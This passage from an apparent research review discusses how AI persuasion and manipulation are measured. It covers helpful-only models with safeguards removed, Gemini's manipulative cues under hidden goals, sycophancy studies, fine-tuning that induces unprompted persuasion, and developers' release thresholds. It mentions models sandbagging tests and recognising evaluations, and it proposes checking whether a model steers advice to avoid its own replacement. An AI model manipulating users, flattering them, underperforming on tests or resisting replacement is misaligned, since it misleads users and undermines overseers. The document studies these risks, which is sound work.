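How refusals are scored affects comparisons between models, but it isn't the only reason tests disagree. Dementaviciute and colleagues measured how similarly the eight reliable tests ranked the models, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average was 0.25 when refusals counted as zero and 0.34 when direct refusals and empty answers were left out. The second figure still includes indirect refusals like GPT-5.6 Sol's, so the full effect of safety training is probably larger than this difference. Even so,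 a model that is good at one kind of persuasion may be worse at another.

### What a version without safeguards can show

A helpful-only model tries to persuade nearly every time, so there is much less uncertainty than with GPT-5.2 about what would have happened in the conversations lost to refusals. Its score is therefore close to the effect per attempt across all the topics tested, including those the released model would avoid. Removing safeguards differs from training a model to persuade, which aims to improve its arguments rather than its willingness to make them.

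The score mainly concerns people who can use a model without its safeguards. The developer's own staff may have such a version. Anyone who downloads an open model can try to remove its refusals, and so could anyone who steals a closed model's files. An attempt rate measured on the released version is weak evidence of what these people could do.

Most users of a commercial chatbot can access only the released version, so an estimate of how much harm they could cause should take its refusals into account. But determined users can reword their requests, and the attempt rate measured on the standard version may then underestimate how often the model would comply. FAR.AI's work with GPT-4o also shows that outsiders can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards, so refusals may not hold even for users who start with only the released version.

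A company that gives its own assistant a hidden aim may not need a version without safeguards, because the released model is unlikely to refuse a task such as recommending one e-book over another. For this kind of influence, the released model is usually the right one to test, with the instructions the company would use.

The two versions may also differ in more than their refusals. Kowal and colleagues warn that removing safeguards can change a model's style and the quality of its answers. The result could be a model that will argue for anything, but badly. They used a method meant to avoid this, and report that their modified GPT-4o was about as persuasive as the original.

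In Costello and colleagues' experiments, the version without safeguards still differed from the standard version in ways that refusals can't explain. It wrote about 820 words per conversation, compared with about 1,250 for the standard version. It also made more false claims when arguing against conspiracy theories (11.8% compared with 4.5%), a task that neither version had any reason to refuse.

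Longer and more informative conversations tend to be more persuasive, so the shorter replies may have hidden some of the effect of removing the safeguards. If so, the 13.6 points understate what the model could do without them. Like any positive result, a helpful-only score is a lower limit on what someone with that version could achieve in the same setting.

Testers could check for such side effects by running both versions on a subject that neither refuses, such as the minimum wage. If the version without safeguards were 3 points less persuasive there, its result on a dangerous subject would probably also be too low. Testers would also need to publish each version's attempt rate and check a sample of conversations for weak arguments, since a model can comply every time and still argue less persuasively than it could.

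## What models do when the instruction to manipulate is taken away

The experiments so far gave a model a side to argue and often told it how. Akbulut and colleagues studied what happens when a model has a goal but no instructions to manipulate. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, investments and health supplements.

One group chatted with a version of the model whose hidden prompt set a goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructed it to use specific manipulative tactics. A second group chatted with the version described earlier, which had only a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive anyone. The control group read the one-sided information cards.

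The researchers looked for eight manipulative cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, vilifying an outside group, casting doubt on other sources of information, making people doubt their own judgement, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. A language model checked every reply in the policy studies. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% from the version given only a goal.

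This large difference in the model's behaviour often made little difference to the people it talked to. The percentages below come from the published counts:

| Outcome | Goal and manipulative tactics | Goal only | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Finance: strengthened their view | 49% | 42% | 17% |
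| Finance: switched to the other fund | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health: strengthened their view | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: switched to the other supplement | 55% | 41% | 46% |

"Strengthened" means that people who were neutral or already leaned toward the model's position moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. The other belief measures cover people who started on the opposite side.

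Akbulut and colleagues compared the two versions of the model on four outcomes in each of the three subjects. Only three of the 12 differences were statistically significant, and in all three the version told to manipulate had the larger effect. It strengthened more people's views on investments, and in the health studies it strengthened more people's preferences and reversed more as well.

The tactics may still have had some effect on the other nine outcomes. The version told to manipulate was at least slightly ahead on all 12, although many of these outcomes come from the same people and so are not independent. For changing sides on policy, its lead was about 3.6 percentage points. A rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of −2.5 to 9.7, so the tactics could have had a worthwhile effect that the study was too small to confirm.

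### Why health was different

In the health studies, the version with only a goal did worse than the information cards at strengthening people's views. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health topics may have kept it close to the facts in its prompt and made it dull to talk to. Participants did find it more repetitive and less knowledgeable in those studies, rating its knowledge at 2.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.1 in finance.

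The cards were also unusually effective in health, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from focus groups. But this cannot explain why the version told to manipulate beat the version with only a goal, since both were compared with the same cards. Participants rated the manipulative version's knowledge at 3.3, so its longer instructions may have given it more to say. The researchers did not count manipulative cues in the health studies, which makes this hard to check.

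Even in the policy studies, which counted the cues, the cues had a mixed relationship with success. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it vilified an outside group or cast doubt on other sources. No cue was significantly associated with what people did afterwards. These are only correlations. The model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little.

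### What the 8.8% measures

Akbulut and colleagues describe the comparison as a way to see the model's "more intrinsic propensity" to manipulate. That is reasonable if they mean a model that already has a goal. But the researchers chose the goal and hid it from the participants, as a company might do with its own chatbot, so the 8.8% figure doesn't measure how often a model would manipulate people on its own initiative.

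The figure is also a share of replies. Each conversation had at least five replies, and if cues occurred at random, about 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one cue. The true share of those conversations is probably lower because cues tend to cluster in the same conversations.

The researchers came closer to removing the goal in a set of simulated conversations, in which another language model played the participant. Some of these included a version of Gemini that they had simply told to help the person reach a decision:

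| Instructions to the model | Replies to real people with a cue | Replies to simulated people with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and manipulative tactics | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Goal only | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Help the person decide | Not tested | 1.9% |

Cues were more than twice as common with simulated people as with real ones. If the same ratio held for the helpful version, its rate with real people would be a little under 1%.

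Some of that remainder may be false alarms. The language model that detected cues was right about 95% of the time on clear examples. On harder cases, which an earlier version had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time, and about 30% of its positive labels were wrong. The helpful version's cues also more often cast doubt on other sources, and sensible advice to double-check a news report could be hard to distinguish from an attempt to isolate someone.

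### Persuasive language in everyday advice

The rate rises to almost 100% with a broader definition of persuasion. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They took the opening questions from 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and explanations of everyday things. A second model played the user in 15 styles, from asking for facts to venting. For comparison, the researchers told the models to be persuasive in some conversations and gave them minimal instructions in the others.

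A language model then searched the replies for 40 persuasive techniques. In the conversations without persuasive instructions, it found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of popular Reddit comments on the same questions.

The list of techniques includes logical argument, evidence and encouragement, so most useful advice would count as persuasive. Logical argument appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies, compared with 22.6% of the Reddit comments. Length may explain part of the gap, because Reddit comments can be very short and a longer reply has more room for a technique. The measure labels nearly every reply as persuasive, so it cannot identify the ones that deserve concern.

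In conversations about mental health, 53.1% of replies contained encouragement, compared with 19.6% overall. The models rarely used the social pressure found in some human comments, such as threats or artificial deadlines. Qwen3 used emotional appeals and affirmation more than the other models did, which suggests that developers' training choices affect how a model influences people.

When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to be persuasive, logical argument became 8.4 percentage points more common and framing, which emphasises some aspects of a subject over others, became 18.4 points more common. Replies that invited users to reflect on the question fell by 17.6 points to 3.7%. Poungpeth and colleagues conclude that studies designed to maximise persuasion bear little resemblance to everyday use. That seems too strong, because the two most common techniques were the same in both conditions.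 But the drop in reflection does suggest that a model told to persuade pushes people in one direction when it would otherwise have helped them think.

The study shows how models talk but not how much influence that talk has, because its users were not people and it did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

### Training that makes a model argue unasked

A developer could also unintentionally make a model more inclined to persuade. Chang, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) with Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old open model. They reused Kowal and colleagues' evaluation, with its simulated users and evaluator model, but removed the instruction to persuade.

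The unmodified model argued for 91% of the harmless factual statements. A good assistant should do this when a user doubts something true, so arguing without being asked is not a fault in itself. The model never argued for serious crimes, but it argued for 23% of the conspiracy theories.

Chang and colleagues first tried *steering*, which adds a pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity to push it towards a trait. Steering towards evil, flattery, making things up or persuasion itself did not reliably make the model argue more often.

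Further training had a much larger effect. In one version, the training data consisted of about 1,000 persuasive arguments on uncontroversial subjects, after the researchers had removed the deceptive ones. In another, it consisted of deliberately villainous replies:

| Subject | Original model | Trained on ordinary persuasion | Trained on villainous replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% | 70% |
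| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 33% | 59% |
| Serious crimes | 0% | 4% | 82% |

The result for ordinary persuasion matters more in practice, since a company might well train a sales assistant on honest sales arguments. With about 100 statements in each group, the increase on conspiracy theories is clearly too large to be due to chance, but the increases on the other two subjects could be. Chang and colleagues also tested only one model and one set of persuasive arguments, and did not have people check the evaluator's labels.

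A model trained this way habitually takes a side. It may not have a goal involving the user, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it would change tactics to achieve one. The finding is therefore evidence that unprompted persuasion can be a side effect of training, but only weak evidence about whether models initiate manipulation on their own.

### Slant in default answers

Recent experiments show that a model can change people's opinions without being told to persuade. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in the UK to rate feminism from 0 ("not gone far enough") to 10 ("gone too far"). Most then spoke with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views aloud. The researchers gave some versions of the model a stance to maintain but did not tell any version to persuade.

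| Stance given to the model | Effect on opinion (points out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | −0.96 |
| None | −0.37 |
| Feminism has gone too far | +0.38 |

The version with no stance moved people towards feminism by about as much as the "too far" version moved them away from it. On a 0 to 100 scale, the shift would be nearly 4 points.

The average result for the two assigned stances is (−0.96 + 0.38) / 2 = −0.29, close to the −0.37 found without an assigned stance. The conversations may therefore have had a built-in lean of about −0.3 points, and the assigned stance may have moved the result about 0.67 points in either direction. If so, an experiment that tests only one side of an issue cannot separate the effect of the instruction from that of the lean. The lean may not come entirely from the model, because people might also find the arguments for one side more convincing.

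Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) covered many more subjects in *DeliberationBench*. They asked 4,088 Americans to discuss policy with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, or to chat about travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points out of 10 on US politics and 1.30 on policy for AI chatbots.

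Those averages include shifts in any direction, even random variation between a person's two answers, so they are not comparable with a persuasive effect. Hewitt and colleagues describe the shifts as modest compared with those in experiments where researchers tell a model to persuade.

They also compared the shifts with results from deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens receives balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. People who talked to a model tended to change their minds on the same questions, and in the same direction, as people in the polls. The travel conversations showed no such pattern. Some of the models' influence may therefore have come from informing people, which few would want to prevent.

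But Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that people may have reached similar results in different ways. The polls, unlike the conversations with models, brought Democrats and Republicans closer together. The six models also had very similar effects. If they share a mistaken lean on some subject, a user could not avoid it by switching to another company's assistant.

### Flattery

Flattery could influence people differently, by making them surer of what they already think. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, even one interaction with a flattering model made people less willing to repair a personal conflict.

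The size of that effect depends on an unusual comparison. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the other model had instructions to criticise the user politely. The experiments therefore show that flattery and criticism lead to different decisions, but not how either decision differs from what people would have decided without AI.

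In Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, while another group had no chatbot. The ordinary chatbot favoured the user's initial leaning, offering 63% more arguments for it than against it.

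Even so, the chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings. The gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations compared with the group that had no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82.3% expected the gap to grow. When the chatbot was told to flatter more, the gap was about the same as with no chat.

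They attribute this to the useful information the ordinary chatbot also supplied, which outweighed the flattery. In tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot made people slightly more accurate. This benefit may not carry over to personal conflicts, where the model has only the user's account and few facts to correct a one-sided story. So both sets of results may be right.

The evidence that ordinary flattery makes people's political opinions more extreme is also weak. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports that standard models had no effect on attitudes in the experiments of *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, although versions instructed to flatter or challenge people sometimes did. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people each discuss policy with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. People changed their opinions at similar rates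 whether the model had no special instructions, flattered them or put accuracy first. But with only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

The version of the model people talked to affected their confidence more than their opinions. People who talked to the version that put accuracy first were more likely than those who talked to the ordinary version to become less sure of their views. An experiment that measures only which side people are on would miss this kind of influence.

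In Frantzi and colleagues' conversations, flattery was not associated with how far opinions moved, though it was related to how people felt about the chat. But almost every conversation contained flattery, leaving very few without it for comparison. The safest reading of all these experiments is that slant and flattery need to be measured separately, and that neither necessarily increases with the other.

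### From what a model cannot do when told to what it cannot do unasked

Tests of instructed persuasion might still limit one kind of unprompted influence. If a model cannot change people's minds when it is trying as hard as it can on someone's orders, it should not be able to do so in pursuit of an aim of its own. The argument is sound if "cannot" refers to the most the model could possibly achieve. But a test result has to be adjusted for the elicitation gap:

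largest possible effect = measured effect + elicitation gap

Suppose a test finds an effect of 1 point, but sampling error means the true effect could be as high as 2. If the elicitation gap is at most 4 points, the model could move people by no more than 6 points under the same conditions, whether or not anyone told it to.

The 4 is the weakest part of this calculation, because instructions can make a model less persuasive, as the information prompt did with GPT-5. A model that chose its own approach would not be limited by a tester's bad instructions. A model with a hidden aim might also have a reason to do badly in the test, so the gap could be largest for the model the test is supposed to clear.

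The conditions also have to match:

| Condition | A typical test | A case that the test would not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Text, with no memory of the person | An assistant that remembers private conversations or can send emails |
| Time | One conversation of 10 to 15 minutes | Months of daily use |
| Audience | Paid strangers | Users who trust the model, or staff who depend on it |

Results can depend substantially on the audience. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against people's own party made it 28% less persuasive. A test on wary people could therefore understate how much the model would persuade trusting ones. Akbulut and colleagues found that participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons of how often people changed their beliefs or took action. Those comparisons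 included people who had only read the cards, so they reflect more than differences in how people respond to AI.

In the policy studies, Gemini did nearly as well with a goal alone as with a goal and a list of tactics. This suggests that once a model has a goal, detailed instructions may add little, and how it got the goal may not matter much either. If so, a model assigned a goal in a test is a fair stand-in for one that formed the same goal itself, at least in a similar conversation. The health results are a reason for caution, because the detailed instructions raised the share of people who switched supplements from 41% to 55%.

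For today's leading models, the argument mostly fails even if all these conditions are met, because it assumes a model that cannot persuade, and these models have shifted opinions by 13 points when told to. The argument could still be useful for harder tasks, such as talking trained auditors into hiding a fault. If a model without safeguards could not do this after serious training and many attempts, its developer would have some reason to think it could not do so on its own initiative during a short text chat.

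### Influence without an aim

The same reasoning does not cover slant or flattery, because the model is not trying to persuade anyone. A model that argues poorly on demand can still mislead many people by repeating an error in every answer.

In Frantzi and colleagues' experiment, the effect without an assigned stance was smaller than the largest effect with one. That is reassuring for a single conversation on that subject. But default answers influence people on every subject they ask about, not just the few chosen for a test of instructed persuasion, and small shifts can add up over repeated use.

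### Why a strong persuader may rarely try

Conversely, a model that persuades well will not necessarily do so often. In simulated conversations, Gemini used manipulative cues in 64.5% of replies under one prompt and 1.9% under another, a 34-fold difference. Its capability was the same under both prompts, so capability cannot have determined the rate.

Training could link the two. If users give flattery better ratings, and a developer trains its model to earn good ratings, the model will learn to flatter. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the version that put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they rated the flattering versions no higher than the ordinary one, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found extra flattery less useful and less enjoyable. Ordinary models may already flatter about as much as people like, which would give developers little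 reason to add flattery and some reason not to remove it.

A low rate is also difficult to confirm. If testers examine *n* conversations and find no manipulation, the highest rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is roughly

3 / *n*

After 6,000 conversations without any manipulation found, the true rate could still be 1 in 2,000. At that rate, an assistant that has 100 million conversations a day, a hypothetical but plausible figure, would produce 50,000 cases daily. Ruling out a rate above 1 in a million would take about 3 million conversations and a detection method with almost no false positives.

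Even that many conversations would help only if in some of them the model had something to gain from manipulation. A model that wanted to stay in service would have no reason to manipulate someone who asked about marketing. Testers would learn more by asking the model, without giving it any goal, whether they should replace it with a competitor's model, and then checking whether its advice changed when a different model was the one to be replaced.

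## Developers' release tests and the rules that rely on them

Google DeepMind uses instructed persuasion to help decide whether a new Gemini model is safe to release. The company tests whether the model has reached a *critical capability level*, a point at which, without precautions, it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In September 2025, the company added a level for harmful manipulation to its safety policy (Google DeepMind, 2025).

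### What Google counts as dangerous manipulation

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets three conditions for this level. The model must be able to change people's beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" over the course of its conversations with them. It must be able to do so in high-stakes situations the company has identified. The likely result must be additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

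A persuasion experiment mainly measures the first condition. Researchers cannot ethically cause severe harm to see whether a model can cause it, so the company has to judge the third condition from other evidence. The company calls the level exploratory and says research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage.

The level applies only to misuse, so it does not cover a model that manipulates people without being told to. It also leaves out lesser harms. In April 2026 the company introduced a lower tier for significant but not severe risks, such as smaller attacks with biological or chemical weapons. It did not create one for manipulation, though it may add more tiers later.

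Because the company tests only some models, it also sets an *alert threshold* below the level itself. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the company explains that if a model stays below this threshold, it assumes that no model developed before the next regular test will reach the critical level. It calls the distance between the two a safety buffer. The assumption is safe if

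safety buffer ≥ elicitation gap + improvement before the next test

Suppose the critical level were a persuasive effect of 20 points and the alert threshold were 14. A model with a measured effect of 13.5 would pass. But if a determined user could increase that effect by 4 points, and the next model added another 3, that user would reach 20.5 points before anyone tested again.

Google defines the critical level only in words, so outsiders cannot work out how large the buffer is.

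### The Gemini 3 Pro result

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people in the UK. Of these, 421 talked to a Gemini model instructed to win them over to a position and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use. The other 189 read cards with common arguments. The researchers measured changes in opinion and willingness to donate money or sign a petition. Akbulut and colleagues later published a much larger version of the study.

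Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both did better than the cards on most measures. The two models did not differ significantly, and their results did not come near the alert threshold. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level.

The company later gave the highest odds ratio for Gemini 3 Pro on any measure of belief change as 3.6. What that means in practice depends on how many people change their minds after reading the cards:

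| Changed their minds after reading cards | Changed their minds after talking to the model, at an odds ratio of 3.6 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 16% |
| 25% | 55% |
| 50% | 78% |

An odds ratio from a study of this size is also imprecise, so the study could easily miss a moderate improvement from one model to the next. If a quarter of the card readers changed their minds and all 421 people in the other group talked to the same model, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2.5 to 5.3, and it would be wider with fewer people per model. Reporting the highest of several odds ratios is cautious, though, because the highest estimate tends to be too high.

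The cards are a reasonable comparison for Google, since its definition concerns harm beyond what people could do without generative AI. But an influence operation without AI could also hire people to argue with targets, and the study did not compare the model with human persuaders.

In the same report, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when told to manipulate and when told only to help a simulated user reach a decision. Google DeepMind saw no evidence that this made the model more effective, and said it would keep monitoring the behaviour and look for ways to reduce it. The increase did not count towards the critical level because the company judges that level mainly by how much people's beliefs and behaviour change.

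This fits a definition that covers only misuse. But Akbulut and colleagues argue that developers need to evaluate and reduce manipulation attempts whether or not they succeed, because an attempt can itself harm the person. On that view, a model that manipulates more often without being told to has become worse, even if it is no more persuasive.

Outside testers also sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful answers. Their test measured how readily the model helps a malicious user, not how persuasive that help would be.

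### Later Gemini models

Google has not run the full test on every model since:

| Model | Date | Basis for the decision on manipulation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Full test | Below the alert threshold |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Results for Gemini 3.1 Pro | Unlikely to reach the critical level |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Results for Gemini 3.1 Pro | Unlikely to reach the critical level |
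| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Studies with human participants | Below the alert threshold |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Results for Gemini 3.7 Flash | Unlikely to reach the critical level |

The highest odds ratio for Gemini 3.1 Pro was again 3.6. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model had some ability to influence people in one-on-one conversations, but gives no figure. The company says it is still developing safeguards because tests may not draw out everything a model can do and malicious users could operate at scale.

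These are all Gemini 3 models. Gemini 4 Argon has a separate entry in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of the company's release documents.

Google DeepMind says in *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) that these models are better at coding and carrying out tasks, but not meaningfully more capable in the areas its safety policy covers. Under the policy, the company can base this judgement on a model's size, origin and general benchmark scores, and may add lighter versions of the safety tests.

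General benchmarks are a poor guide to persuasion. A change in post-training, like the one that probably made GPT-4o more persuasive, could do the same to another model without raising its benchmark scores. Full human studies are slow and expensive, so skipping one for a modest update is understandable, but a short test on people, with the same prompt and topics each time, would be a better check than benchmarks.

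### Whether the test supports an upper limit

Google treats "threshold not reached" as an upper limit on what anyone could do with a model. Under the company's framework, a model that reaches none of the levels poses an acceptable risk because it "should not possess the capabilities" needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. The published persuasion test is too limited to support that claim.

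Google DeepMind acknowledges that other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers do (the elicitation gap), and says its tests need to be conservative as a result. Its cybersecurity test reflects this. It gave Gemini 3 Pro a search tool and 75 attempts at each challenge, and one success was enough. The manipulation test, however, gave the model one set of instructions and averaged the results across participants. The published description mentions no training for persuasion and no second model to choose the best replies, although Hackenburg and colleagues had already shown that such methods could make models more persuasive.

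It is also unclear from the description whether the tested model had its safeguards. This matters less for government policy than for health, where Akbulut and colleagues thought safeguards might have made Gemini less persuasive. King says the research did not cover manipulation on subjects such as terrorism, which Google tests separately. She also lists future work on audio, video and models that can take actions, so a result from text chats may not apply to a voice assistant.

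A model could also do badly on a test on purpose. Google DeepMind ran automated checks for this in every area and found no examples, but it describes reading transcripts by hand only for its tests of AI research and misalignment. By August 2026, the company had reported that Gemini 3.7 Flash could correctly recognise when it was being tested. A chat with a real person may look less like a test than a programming exercise does, but a prompt that lists manipulative tactics could reveal that it is one.

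The test does support the narrower claim that, under the same instructions and with similar participants, Gemini 3 Pro was not clearly more persuasive than a model that was already public. If people had not used the older model to cause severe harm, that is some reason to expect they won't use the new one to do so, at least for a while. The argument would be stronger if Google published how often people had tried to misuse the older model in this way.

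Google also has reasons not to demand more before a release. It argues that manipulation would cause harm more slowly than other dangerous capabilities, and that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. It uses this argument to justify less costly security for models that reach the manipulation level. If Google is right, mistakenly releasing a manipulative model would be easier to correct than releasing one that helped someone build a weapon.

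The company could still release a model that reached the level, but it would have to add safeguards and make a documented case that the remaining risk was acceptable. It could take into account whether competitors already offered equally capable models with weaker safeguards.

To use its result as an upper limit, Google would need to test a version of the model without safeguards, over repeated conversations, after serious efforts to make it more persuasive. It would also need to explain how it infers harm on a severe scale from an odds ratio, since a ratio of 3.6 could be harmless in a chatbot with 200 users and serious in one that advises millions before an election.

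### Why OpenAI and Anthropic chose differently

xAI also treats manipulation as a dangerous capability. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) puts it in the same group as cyberattacks and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and assesses it separately from the model's behaviour when people try to misuse it. OpenAI used to do something similar, but stopped.

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tracked persuasion along with cybersecurity, weapons and models' ability to act autonomously. The company's tests at the time included games that tested whether one model could con another out of money or trick it into saying a secret word. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list. The revised framework tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm would be either immediate or impossible to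 remedy.

The company said it would instead deal with persuasion through its written rules for how its models should behave, its limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

There is a good case for investigating real influence operations rather than relying on laboratory tests. As the earlier campaign example suggests, a persuasive effect measured in a laboratory is a poor guide to how many people a propagandist will reach. Investigators can look at real accounts and their audiences. An influence operation also takes time, so a company may be able to close the accounts before they do much damage.

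But the approach depends on noticing the harm. Investigators can look for a network of fake accounts, but a slight slant in an assistant's answers leaves no such network. A government that runs an open model on its own computers is also out of OpenAI's reach. Dropping the threshold kept OpenAI from treating a low score as proof of safety, but it also removed the fixed score above which OpenAI would have had to make a decision.

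The most useful missing evidence is how many operations OpenAI's investigators fail to catch. The company could ask an outside team to run harmless covert campaigns on its platform and see what share its investigators found. If they found 18 of 20, OpenAI could reasonably put some trust in its monitoring, although a government with more experience might be harder to catch.

Anthropic also left persuasion out of the formal commitments in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but said the capability was not yet well enough understood to include. This is a fair point, given how much results depend on the prompt, the audience and the comparison. A threshold based on a poor test could delay a harmless model or allow the release of a dangerous one. But waiting for a better test is also risky, because developers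 keep releasing models in the meantime.

Kowal and colleagues found low rates of attempted persuasion on extreme topics for recent GPT and Claude models, which fills part of the gap these policies leave. These rates measure how the released models respond to straightforward misuse, but not how persuasive the models would be without safeguards or how often they manipulate people unprompted. A low compliance rate in a release document would leave the same two questions open.

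### What the European rules ask for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. For the most advanced models, the Code requires developers to assess four kinds of large-scale risk, one of which is harmful manipulation. It describes this as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The description particularly emphasises multi-turn conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

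The Code is unusually specific about elicitation. Developers have to minimise the chance that a test understates what a model can do, including when the model underperforms on purpose. They have to match the effort realistic malicious users could make, and give the model the tools it is likely to have in ordinary use. The Code mentions further training, better prompts and more computing power as methods of elicitation.

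Those requirements come close to the conditions under which a low score would set an upper limit on misuse. If testers try as hard as any attacker and still find little effect, an attacker is unlikely to do much better under the same conditions. But developers can match an attacker's software more easily than his methods, because matching his methods of persuasion could mean lying to vulnerable people for months, which no ethics committee would allow.

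Google's published test does not show that the company has met this standard, though Google may have given regulators more detail than it made public. The missing evidence includes a comparison of the test prompt with the best methods available to a well-funded campaign, and studies of hidden influence over repeated conversations. Results from paid volunteers are also weak evidence about decision-makers, who may have more expertise and advisers to consult.

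Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, instead bans certain practices outright. One part covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies if the system materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Another part covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

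A model's score on a persuasion test shows very little about whether its use would violate Article 5. A highly persuasive model that gives people accurate reasons to exercise would not break the ban, but a much weaker one could if a company used it to frighten confused elderly customers into handing over their savings. The provider does not have to intend the harm.

For ethical reasons, Akbulut and colleagues designed their experiments to avoid causing the significant harm described in Article 5, but they point out that small harms to individuals could add up to a large harm to society. The Act's introductory text, in its discussion of vulnerable people, also mentions harm that accumulates over time, which an experiment with one conversation cannot measure.

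To apply Article 5 to a particular product, a regulator would need to know what the operator told the model to do, who used it and what they lost. If a lender's chatbot steered customers towards expensive loans, the regulator would learn far more about a breach from the chatbot's hidden instructions, a sample of conversations and a comparison of its users with similar customers who did not use it than from the model's odds ratio against a set of cards.

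## Evidence from campaigns, influence operations and everyday use

After the US midterm elections of November 2026, Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs that campaigns and propagandists were using chatbots to change minds on a large scale, and found none. If chatbots can out-argue champion debaters, they should be doing so by now. He concludes that success in studies does not carry over to real political persuasion. He calls the studies "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have volunteered their attention and probably don't hold their views very strongly. Simon made a related argument in September, but he accepts that chatbots can persuade people and expects a shortage of attention to limit what they achieve.

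If a lack of attention is the whole explanation, a chatbot should be about as persuasive as in the laboratory wherever people already listen to it. If study participants are unusually easy to persuade, it should be less persuasive even there.

### Texting voters with a chatbot

Some midterm campaigns used chatbots to text voters, the closest real-world match to the experiments. The campaign gives a vendor its speeches, press releases and positions, and the chatbot bases its answers on them. According to a Republican strategist in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), a person almost always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over when a voter replies.

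Few voters converse with campaign chatbots. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 recipients, or 1.7%, had a back-and-forth conversation with the chatbot. If each of those conversations moved the voter by 10 points, which would be a good laboratory result, the average effect per targeted voter would be 0.017 × 10 = 0.17 points.

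Vector Political, a Democratic firm that runs such chatbots for campaigns, has published totals that imply a similar rate:

| Who reported the figures | Texts sent | Conversations | Conversations per 100 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsi's campaign | 23,000 | About 400 | 1.7 |
| Vector Political, July 2026 | 2.5 million | 20,000 to 30,000 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Vector Political, later total | Over 3 million | Over 35,000 | About 1.2 |

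Vector also says that 5% to 10% of people respond. Both claims could be true if many responses are a single word, such as a request to stop, or if each voter received several texts. The 0.17-point figure also depends on how many texts each voter received. If Parsi's campaign texted everyone twice, it reached 11,500 people, and the effect per targeted voter would be 0.35 points.

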